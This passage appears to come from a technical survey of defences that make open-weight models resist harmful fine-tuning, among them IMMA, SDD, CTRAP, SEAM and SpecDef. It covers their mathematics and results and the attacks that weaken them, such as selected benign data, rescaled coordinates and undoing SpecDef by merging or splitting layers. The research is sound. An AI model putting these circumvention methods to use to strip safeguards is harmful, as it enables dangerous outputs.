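Here $\phi$ stands for the weights the attacker trains, such as the small matrices in LoRA. The right-hand part simulates the attacker, who trains $\phi$ on one batch of pictures, $x_{\text{sim}}$. The left-hand part adjusts the released weights $\theta$ to raise the loss on a second batch, $x_{\text{def}}$. IMMA draws both batches independently from the same proxy set, so the defender tests the simulated attacker partly on pictures that were not in the batch it just trained on.

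Training $\phi$ to completion in every round would take too long. Zheng and Yeh instead take one gradient step per round and carry $\phi$ over to the next, so the simulated attacker keeps improving. When they left out the carry-over, an attacker could still teach the model the target concept. They change only the released model's cross-attention layers, which combine information from the text and the picture.

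In the main experiment, Zheng and Yeh started with versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, from which another method had erased one object, such as a parachute or a church. They used the original Stable Diffusion to make 20 pictures of each object for the defence and 20 different ones for the attack. Then they fine-tuned the models with LoRA and used an image classifier to check whether the erased object had returned. Without IMMA, three epochs of fine-tuning raised the average share of recognisable pictures across ten objects from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, the share after fine-tuning was 2.2%.

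The protection damaged the model's ability to draw other things. Average accuracy on the nine non-target objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. The model immunized against garbage trucks did worst, with accuracy falling from 63.8% to 25.5%.

Both sets of pictures came from the same generator, so this experiment tests whether IMMA works on new samples from a familiar distribution. In other experiments, Zheng and Yeh had the attacker use a placeholder word for the new object that was different from the one used in the defence, because a real defender would not know the attacker's choice. They also added JPEG-compressed pictures to the proxy set so that IMMA would also work on compressed pictures. Widening the proxy set helps with variations that the defender has thought of.

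IMMA's results were more mixed when fine-tuning used small sets of real photographs to teach a model particular objects. With one method, DreamBooth, IMMA reduced the similarity between the model's pictures and the target object by an average of 2% on one measure and 12% on another, but the similarity increased for a chair and a lighthouse.

IMMA mainly protects against one concept at a time, while MIMA immunizes a model against several at once. The developer still has to choose the concepts and find data for them. Neither method is designed to protect an artist the developer leaves out, and even for a concept that was included, an attacker may use pictures unlike the developer's. Li and colleagues found that changes to the attack, including its data, substantially weakened both methods.

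### Harmless data that weakens safeguards

Many people who fine-tune a model have no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following data can weaken refusals, so the proxy-data assumption may not cover a user who intends no harm.

The reason for this is not obvious. Earlier studies suggest that refusals depend on a small set of directions in the space of weights. If training on mathematics moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost certainly miss them. In $n$ dimensions, a random step has an expected $d/n$ of its squared length along any fixed set of $d$ perpendicular directions. With 3 billion weights and 100 such directions, that share is one part in 30 million.

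Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out in a safe direction and then curve towards a sensitive one. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals. If the released model is already optimal by this measure, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights reduces it by about

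$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Moving a given distance does more damage in directions where $F$ is large.

Their explanation, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition, has three parts:

1. A small number of directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$.
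2. The first gradient of the new task, $g$, has almost no component in those directions.
3. As training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. A number $\gamma$ gives the minimum strength of this effect at the start of training.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time $t$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

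The first term is the initial direction, which is nearly harmless by the second condition. The next term comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, and by the third condition it points partly in sensitive directions. Movement in those directions therefore grows like $t^2$, and the damage grows like $t^4$ because it depends on the square of that movement.

A model with two weights illustrates this. The weight $w$ matters only for the new task, $s$ matters for safety, and both start at zero. The new task's loss is $-w-ws$, and the safety damage is $50s^2$. At the start, the task gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training changes only $w$. But once $w$ is positive, increasing $s$ also lowers the task loss, so $s$ starts to rise. It reaches about 0.005 at training time $t=0.1$, 0.02 at $t=0.2$ and 0.08 at $t=0.4$. The damage at those times is about 0.001, 0.02 and 0.33. Each doubling of the training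 time multiplies the damage by roughly 16, which could look like a sudden failure to someone who tests the model only occasionally.

Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable when the three conditions hold. They found evidence for the first condition in real models, but computing the curvature needed to check the third would have taken too much compute. Their bound on the damage also allows an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't establish that every harmless training run follows this pattern.

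To test how much the data matters, researchers fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets, then had another AI model grade their responses to 520 harmful requests for harmfulness, from 1 (harmless) to 5. The 100 selected instructions in the table come from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and were chosen using an earlier method that compares gradients.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
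|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training on a hundred school mathematics problems greatly weakened the Qwen model's safeguards but had very little effect on the Llama model's. Training the Llama model with LoRA on mathematics or dialogue summaries did not raise its score, so harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken safeguards. Bad medical advice is a doubtful example of harmless data, although it contains no examples of complying with openly harmful requests.

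The selected instructions are the most worrying case for a defender. When Springer and colleagues trained all of the Llama model's weights, 100 random instructions raised its score to 1.76, while the selected ones raised it to 3.70. An attacker who has downloaded a model does not need to hide harmful data, but might still prefer data like this if the developer built the safeguard to resist only openly harmful examples.

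Springer and colleagues also tried to identify dangerous training runs from the weight changes alone. Their overlap score approximates $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$ and doesn't require testing the model's responses. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but not the selected Alpaca instructions. The separation was not clear with LoRA, perhaps because LoRA changes the model's most important directions. A developer could use such a score to warn customers about common datasets before release, but the score would not stop anyone from training on them.

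### What the attacker is assumed to minimise

Most defences assume that the attacker minimises only the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, as most published attacks do. But an attacker can use any loss, including DPO, or use reinforcement learning to train the model towards responses that score well. The workshop paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that some attackers do not train the model at all. No assumption about training loss covers these attackers.

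An attacker can also take general ability into account during training. A simple way to write this is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the capability loss and $\mu$ sets how much the attacker cares about it. The usual assumption is that $\mu = 0$. This is an odd way to represent someone who needs a model that is both harmful and capable, but it may describe an attacker who simply runs standard software on a harmful dataset.

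The value of $\mu$ matters most for what Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction defences, which are designed to make harmful training ruin the model. Even if such a defence works, the attacker loses only that training run and can try something else on the original downloaded file.

### SDD

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-Degraded Defense, which needs only ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. For example, a request for help with bullying a child might be paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program compared the meaning of each request and answer and replaced any answer that was too closely related, in case it helped with the request.

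Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a defender cannot know the attacker's loss. They represent the attacker's aim as making a harmful answer $y_c$ more likely to win a comparison with the model's original answer $y_o$:

$$\max_\theta\; p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x) = \max_\theta \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_o)}},$$

where $x$ is the request and $r$ scores an answer. Raising this probability pushes the original answer down. In a model trained with SDD, the original answer is fluent and informative, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to damage the model's ability to produce good answers in general.

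The last step is uncertain. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers lowers the probability of other answers to the same request, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But a model could learn not to answer a question about bullying with a biography and still produce the biography when asked for it. Chen and colleagues prove that general ability falls for some settings of a simplified model, but not that every attack on a real language model has this effect.

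The SDD experiments are more encouraging. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and measured the share of responses that received the highest harmfulness rating. The rates were 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0% without SDD and 0% in all three cases with it, although some responses may still have been harmful to a lesser degree. On a version of Llama 2 without chat training, the rates were 15% to 21% with SDD and 43% to 57% without it.

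The SDD chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, also fell sharply after the attack, from 47.0% to 29.3%. Harmless fine-tuning raised the original score to 49.1%. The comparison does not include the undefended model after the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall SDD caused. The proxy data at least differed from the attack data, since the defence took its harmful requests from BeaverTails and the attack used AdvBench.

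### CTRAP

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *CTRAP* that methods for removing harmful knowledge leave the model's general ability to learn intact. In their tests, two such methods slowed harmful learning at first, but after about 400 steps the models' losses on harmful data were close to an undefended model's. Yi and colleagues therefore tried to make harmful training destroy the general ability that the attacker depends on.

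They define collapse as giving the same token $e$, such as "error", whatever the context:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The pairs $(x, y)$ come from ordinary conversations, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The loss is low if the model predicts $e$ at every position. A released model with a low collapse loss would be useless, so CTRAP applies this loss only after a simulated harmful step:

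$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big).$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The second trains it to collapse if it moves a distance set by $\alpha$ down the harmful gradient. The simulated attacker follows only $\nabla\mathcal{L}_h$, so the assumption about the loss is built into the formula.

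CTRAP did well against the attacks that Yi and colleagues ran. After they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 harmful examples, a classifier rated 11.3% of the model's question-and-answer pairs as harmful with CTRAP, compared with 65.5% with ordinary safety training. When harmful examples made up a quarter of an otherwise harmless dataset, the rates were 3.3% and 28.4%. Accuracy after harmless fine-tuning was about the same with and without CTRAP.

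The harmful rate depended on the size of the simulated step. In one test, it was 2.2% at $\alpha=0.1$, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1. Yi and colleagues suggest that steps that are too small or too large do not represent the real attack properly.

The evidence that collapse caused the low rates is less direct. The paper's main results measure harmfulness but not general ability after an attack. Its plots show the collapse loss rising during harmful training, but by the formula above it should fall as a model collapses. An example response is more convincing, because it starts with a few ordinary words and then repeats "error" over and over. Yi and colleagues also designed CTRAP for a fine-tuning service, where the attacker supplies only data, and they drew the attack examples from the same distribution as the defender's.

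### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, which tries to make the harmful and capability gradients point in opposite directions. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_c$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM minimises their cosine similarity,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_h^{\top} g_c}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert},$$

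which is $-1$ when they are exactly opposed. An attacker who takes a step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient changes the capability loss by about $-\eta\,g_h^{\top}g_c$. If the similarity is negative, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks.

The full loss has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta).$$

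One loss term raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training steps, which do more damage to the model. Another trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also proved necessary to keep the released model useful. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, attacks left the model's general ability almost unchanged, so this term seems to cause the self-destruction.

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$ is difficult because it already contains gradients, and its own gradient involves the matrices of second derivatives, $H_h$ and $H_c$. If $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_c$ are the two gradients scaled to length 1 and $s$ is their cosine similarity, then

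$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h(\hat g_c - s\,\hat g_h)}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_c(\hat g_h - s\,\hat g_c)}{\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

Wang and colleagues avoid computing the matrices by measuring how each gradient changes over a very short distance $r$. For any direction $\delta$,

$$H_h\delta \approx \frac{g_h(\theta+r\delta)-g_h(\theta)}{r}.$$

They used $r=0.001$. Much smaller or larger values either damaged the released model or weakened the self-destruction.

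SEAM was tested by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at five learning rates. The table gives a harmfulness score from an automatic classifier and the average accuracy on four general tests, both in per cent. In the last two columns, SEAM's proxy data came from seven of the BeaverTails categories and the attacker's data came from the other seven.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability | SEAM, unseen categories: harmfulness | SEAM, unseen categories: ability |
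|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After the attacks, the undefended model was very harmful and had lost almost no general ability. The SEAM model resisted the weaker attacks and collapsed under the stronger ones. Before the attacks, SEAM had reduced average ability only from 51.6% to 50.8%.

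The results for unseen categories were also good, with one exception. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. The gentlest attack with unseen categories met that standard, leaving the model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% general ability. Its harmfulness was still lower than the undefended model's 27.1% in the same test.

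### When one step can improve both losses

SEAM's coupling works against an attacker who follows the harmful gradient. It does not follow that every way of lowering the harmful loss damages the model, as a small example shows. Consider a model with two weights, and suppose that at release

$$g_h = (1, 0), \qquad g_c = (-0.8, 0.6).$$

Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine similarity is $-0.8$, so they are strongly but not exactly opposed. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, each loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient and $\Delta$.

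An attacker who considers only the harmful loss might move by $(-0.1, 0)$. The harmful loss falls by 0.1, while the capability loss rises by $(-0.8)(-0.1) = 0.08$. If the attacker keeps taking steps like this, the model will become more harmful and less useful, which is the result SEAM is designed to produce.

The change $(-0.02, -0.06)$ lowers the harmful loss by 0.02 and changes the capability loss by $0.016 - 0.036 = -0.02$, so both losses fall. Moving by $(-0.06, -0.08)$, which is the same distance as the first step, lowers the harmful loss by 0.06 and leaves the capability loss unchanged, since $0.048 - 0.048 = 0$.

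The same is true in any number of dimensions. For two non-zero gradients with cosine similarity $s$, moving in the direction $-(\hat g_h + \hat g_c)$ changes each loss at a rate proportional to $-(1+s)$, which is negative unless $s=-1$. To first order, then, some step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

It would be hard to make the gradients on harmful and harmless data exactly opposed. SEAM computes them from samples of each, and an attacker's harmful examples, or the abilities they care about, will give somewhat different gradients. The gradients also change as soon as the attacker starts training, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

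Partial opposition can still slow an attacker down. If the attacker keeps the capability loss from rising, the harmful loss can fall at no more than $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times its fastest rate, which is 60% when $s=-0.8$ and 14% when $s=-0.99$. The calculation covers only a very short step, so a direction that improves both losses at the start may not lead to a model that is both harmful and capable.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks that mixed harmful examples with ordinary instructions, which gives the attacker some reason to preserve general ability. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6%, while SEAM's reached only 9.5%. SEAM's general ability was 50.8%, almost the same as before the attack. The model had not self-destructed, so something else must have kept its harmfulness low in this test, probably the terms that raise the harmful loss and train refusals.

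Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM held up when the attacker added a term for harmless tasks to the training loss. These results suggest that giving $\mu$ a positive value is not enough to defeat SEAM. But they leave open whether SEAM would withstand an attack designed to teach one specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which is probably closer to what a serious attacker would want.

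## Assumptions about the attacker's optimiser and starting point

SEAM and CTRAP depend on guesses about the attacker's data and loss. To prove that harmful training will be slow, a defender also has to assume something about how the attacker changes the weights. Defenders usually assume that the attacker starts from exactly the weights the developer released and follows the gradient, with one learning rate for the whole model. The defender can then use the fact that gradient methods have to take small steps where the loss curves sharply.

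### Why curvature limits the step size

Consider a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. The slope at $w$ is $hw$, and $h$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_t = (1-\eta h)\,w_t.$$

The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if $1-\eta h$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so the learning rate $\eta$ must be below $2/h$. A learning rate of 2 therefore made no progress in the hitting-time example, where $h=1$.

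The loss of a model with many weights has different curvatures in different directions, described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Near a minimum, gradient descent behaves as if each of the Hessian's principal directions were a separate one-weight problem, but all share one learning rate $\eta$. The sharpest direction, with curvature $h_{\max}$, therefore limits $\eta$ to less than $2/h_{\max}$ for the whole model. If the flattest direction has a much smaller curvature $h_{\min}$, progress along it is slow. The ratio $\kappa = h_{\max}/h_{\min}$ is the condition number.

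The loss of a language model is not a simple bowl, but a similar limit applies if its curvature never exceeds $h_{\max}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta h_{\max}}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\rVert^2.$$

Every step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero if the learning rate is below $2/h_{\max}$. The loss may still fall at higher learning rates, but this inequality doesn't guarantee it.

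### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two weights and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u^2 + 0.01\,v^2\big).$$

The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, so the condition number is 100 and the learning rate must be below 2. At a learning rate of 1, $u$ reaches zero in one step, but $v$ shrinks by only 1% per step. Cutting the error in $v$ tenfold takes 230 steps, because $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. Raising the learning rate almost to 2 only halves the number of steps.

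Suppose the attacker stores $v' = v/10$ instead of $v$, and changes the program to multiply $v'$ by 10 wherever the model uses $v$. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss in terms of the stored numbers is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2+v'^2)$. Both curvatures are now 1, and one step at a learning rate of 1 brings both weights to zero.

In general, if the attacker trains $\theta' = A\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the original weights move by

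$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

In their October 2026 paper on certificates, Rosati and colleagues derive this formula for rescalings that leave the loss unchanged. Here $A$ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so $v$ gets a learning rate 100 times higher than $u$. Conversely, a developer can publish a model in coordinates that make a one-step attack take 230 steps, but the attacker can change the coordinates back before training.

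An attacker could also get around the problem by freezing $u$ and training $v$ alone at a learning rate of 100, or by using Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Either brings $v$ to zero in one step. Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight, also works well in this example, but it helps much less if the sharp and flat directions are mixtures of weights, such as $a+b$ and $a-b$.

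### Condition-number immunization

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tried to give a model a high condition number on a harmful task and a low one on its original task. Their theory covers a narrow kind of attack. The released model turns an input $x$ into features $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is a square matrix. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and trains only a final linear layer $w$ on top of it, which is known as a linear probe. If $X_H$ contains the harmful inputs and $Y$ the desired outputs, the attacker uses gradient descent to solve

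$$\min_w\;\lVert X_H\theta w - Y\rVert^2.$$

Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian with respect to $w$ is

$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H.$$

This doesn't depend on $w$ or $Y$, so the curvature stays the same throughout training and the developer can calculate it before release.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three requirements. The condition number for the harmful task must be much higher than it would be if the attacker trained on the raw inputs. The condition number for the original task must be no higher than it would be with the raw inputs. The model must also still perform well on the original task.

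For example, suppose $K_H$ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, while the matching matrix for the original task has 1 and 100. If $\theta$ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the harmful task's condition number rises from 1 to 100 and the original task's falls from 100 to 1. Since $\theta$ is invertible, the final layer can compensate for it and the model loses no accuracy. If the two tasks had the same matrix $K$, they would have the same Hessian, and no choice of $\theta$ could slow training on one without slowing it on the other.

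Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the model's original training, one to raise the harmful condition number and one to lower the other. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a small enough gradient step on each penalty changes the condition number in the intended direction. They report that the method also worked on deep image classifiers, which their theory does not cover.

In the linear setting, an attacker can use standard software to solve a least-squares problem exactly, without gradient descent. The attacker could also ignore the released features and train on the raw inputs, which is the easier task that the definition uses for comparison. Both options are harder with a deep network, but there the attacker can train the features as well as the final layer.

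### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

The argument for condition-number immunization relies on a standard result about losses whose curvature is at least $h_{\min} > 0$ everywhere. With a suitable fixed learning rate,

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the attacker's ideal solution. When $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But the inequality only gives a maximum for the remaining error, so it tells the attacker how many steps are sufficient. A certificate of resistance has to prove how many are necessary.

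Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, arguing that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. In the two-parameter example, the condition number is 100, and the inequality guarantees that 459 steps are enough to cut the distance to the solution tenfold. An attacker who starts at $u=0$, $v=1$ needs 230 steps, but one who starts at $u=1$, $v=0$ needs only one.

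*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* has the same problem. It gives two results that it calls lower bounds on the number of steps $k$:

$$k \ge \frac{\big(h_{\max}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert\big)^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2h_{\max}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

The left-hand bound is for plain gradient descent to reduce the size of the gradient to $\epsilon$. The other is for Nesterov's method, a faster version with momentum, to bring a convex loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. In both proofs, Rosati and colleagues take a known upper limit on the remaining gradient or loss and calculate when that limit reaches $\epsilon$. The results therefore also show how many steps suffice. Nesterov's method is optimal in that no method using only gradients has a better worst-case rate for smooth convex losses, but this does not show that a particular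 released model is one of the hard cases.

A simple bound in the other direction is possible for a convex loss, which always lies above its tangent lines. One step of gradient descent then cannot lower the loss by more than $\eta\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\rVert^2$. If the gradient never gets longer than $G$, an attack that has to bring the loss from $\mathcal{L}_0$ down to $\epsilon$ needs at least

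$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\epsilon}{\eta\,G^2}$$

steps. In the two-parameter example, starting at $v=1$ with a learning rate of 1, the loss has to fall from 0.005 to 0.00005 and the gradient starts at 0.01. The bound is 50 steps. This is well below the true figure of 230, but it does prove resistance to that attack.

A developer could not rely on a value of $G$ measured at release, because a language model's loss is not convex and its gradient may grow during training. The measurement would be enough if the loss were convex and the learning rate were below $2/h_{\max}$, because the gradient would then never grow.

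### How SpecDef raises curvature

SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, comes from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (February 2026). It makes some of a model's weights enormous and adds other weights that cancel the effect on the outputs. This is meant to raise the curvature of the loss so much that a learning rate low enough for stable training would be too low to change the model.

The method uses singular values. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks them by factors called singular values. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1(W)$, is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector.

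To see how singular values affect curvature, consider a network with one weight in each of three layers, so that its output is $f = cbax$. The mixed second derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$, so making the middle weight larger increases the curvature between the other two. For full-size layers, Rosati and colleagues look for a block of the Hessian that is a product $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. They prove that

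$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2$$

for any choice of the singular values $\sigma_{r_1}(A)$ and $\sigma_{r_2}(C)$. The two angles measure how poorly the directions that the matrices stretch line up. In tests on small networks, a middle matrix with a largest singular value of 1,000 gave an average bound of 309, while the Hessian's largest singular value averaged 580.

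The bound is zero if one of the cosines is zero, and it does not apply to ordinary linear regression, which has no block of the required form. The bound is on the curvature of the network's output. To apply it to the loss, Rosati and colleagues assume that the model is still far from fitting the harmful data, because another part of the loss's Hessian can dominate once the model fits the data well.

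This is a true lower bound on curvature, which is what a defender wants. But high curvature alone does not prove that an attack needs many steps, so the evidence for SpecDef's resistance is partly experimental.

### The compensating layer

To apply SpecDef, the developer selects a few layers and multiplies the largest singular values of each weight matrix by a number $\alpha$. This gives a new matrix $W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$. The developer then inserts an extra linear layer straight after it:

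$$C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

If the original singular values are 3 and 1 and the developer multiplies the larger by 10,000, $W'$ has singular values 30,000 and 1. The new layer multiplies the enlarged direction by 1/10,000, which restores the original output. Processing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

An example with one weight per layer shows why training becomes difficult. Suppose the original weight was 1, so the model now has $w'=10{,}000$ followed by $c=1/10{,}000$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(cw'-y)^2$, the curvature with respect to $c$ is $w'^2$, or 100 million, so plain gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below about 0.00000002. At half that rate, $c$ still adjusts quickly, but gradient descent would need about 230 million steps to reduce the error tenfold along a direction elsewhere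 in the model with a curvature of 1. Rounding the weights may also erase steps that small.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, changing 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. One version had been trained to lose its biosecurity knowledge, and the attack tried to restore it. The other was the ordinary model, which the attack fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers. The table gives average results over three runs at a learning rate of 0.000001, the lowest in the comparison. As in the tests of TAR, a run ended when the model passed 60%, broke or ran out of steps.

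| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Biosecurity accuracy (%) | Runs that broke the model | Harmfulness score (%) | Runs that broke the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 61.6 | none | 61.9 | none |
| 1,000 | 42.4 | some | 67.4 | some |
| 10,000 | 20.4 | all | 61.7 | some |
| 1,000,000 | 21.6 | all | 4.3 | all |

Every attack at the highest multiplier broke the model, as did every attack at the four higher learning rates. Lower multipliers could help the attacker. Harmful fine-tuning runs lasted an average of 293 steps on the undefended model and 13 at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, though not all of the short runs broke the model. Rosati and colleagues explain that a larger multiplier also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training if the steps remain stable.

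SpecDef left the released model's general abilities almost unchanged. Even at $\alpha$ = 1 billion, scores on four standard tests moved by no more than one percentage point.

Optimisers that estimate curvature still failed when the multiplier was high enough. Even Muon broke the model in every run at $\alpha = 100{,}000$. Rosati and colleagues could compute the whole Hessian for a small network trained to separate two spirals of points. SpecDef had put most of the extra curvature between weights in different layers, which methods that correct each weight or layer separately cannot account for. Even after the researchers retuned the learning rate, Adam reached only 64.8% accuracy on this task, compared with 80.6% before SpecDef and about 50% for guessing.

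### Undoing SpecDef

All these attacks began with the weights as released. An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply $C$ by $W'$ and replace both with the result, the original matrix $W$. This takes one matrix multiplication per layer and leaves a smaller model with its original curvature. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can do this. They had found a more general attack that works even when the attacker cannot find the original matrices, so they did not try to hide the extra layers.

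Suppose the largest singular value in any of a model's $n$ weight matrices is $M$. The attacker replaces each matrix with a product of $k$ matrices and divides the stretching evenly among them, so that none has a singular value above $M^{1/k}$. The outputs stay the same. With $k=2$, for example, the two largest singular values must multiply to $M$. If one is $r$, the other is $M/r$, and the larger of the two is smallest when both equal $\sqrt{M}$. The limit theorem generalises this: to bring every singular value down to $M^{1/k}$, the attacker needs to add at most

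$$(k-1)\,n$$

linear layers. The cost therefore grows in proportion to $k$ and to the number of layers in the model. The defender's multiplier has a much weaker effect. A singular value of 1 million comes down to 100 with $k=3$, and a singular value of 1 trillion with $k=6$, so squaring the defender's number only doubles $k$.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on one layer of the Llama model that had lost its biosecurity knowledge, with a fixed learning rate of 0.00003. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, the attack needed one added layer and 130 steps to pass 60%. At 1 million it needed two added layers and 100 steps, and at 1 billion it needed three added layers and 30 steps. The attack on the undefended model took 80 steps. The attack succeeded whenever each layer's share of the multiplier was about 316 or less, and failed when the share was 1,000.

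Undoing SpecDef takes more memory and compute when the developer applies it throughout the model, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. To undo it on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger at $\alpha = 100{,}000$ and six times larger at 1 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary gaming computer could handle that, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would require much more memory and compute.

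### What the limit theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues extend the result beyond SpecDef by proving that a developer can raise a network's curvature without limit only by changing its weight matrices. The proof assumes that inputs are bounded and that the functions between layers have bounded slopes and curvatures, which is approximately true of most modern networks. Any defence that depends on making curvature arbitrarily high must therefore use large singular values, which the attacker can divide among extra layers.

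The paper concludes that any method that maximises the time needed for harmful training is vulnerable to this attack, but its theorems support a narrower claim. They show that an attacker can reduce large singular values, and the experiments show that harmful training then works. The theorems do not cover defences that slow training without creating large singular values. The paper's appendix finds that TAR, RepNoise and several other defences hardly change the singular values, and suggests that these defences make the loss unusually flat along the directions that matter for the attack.

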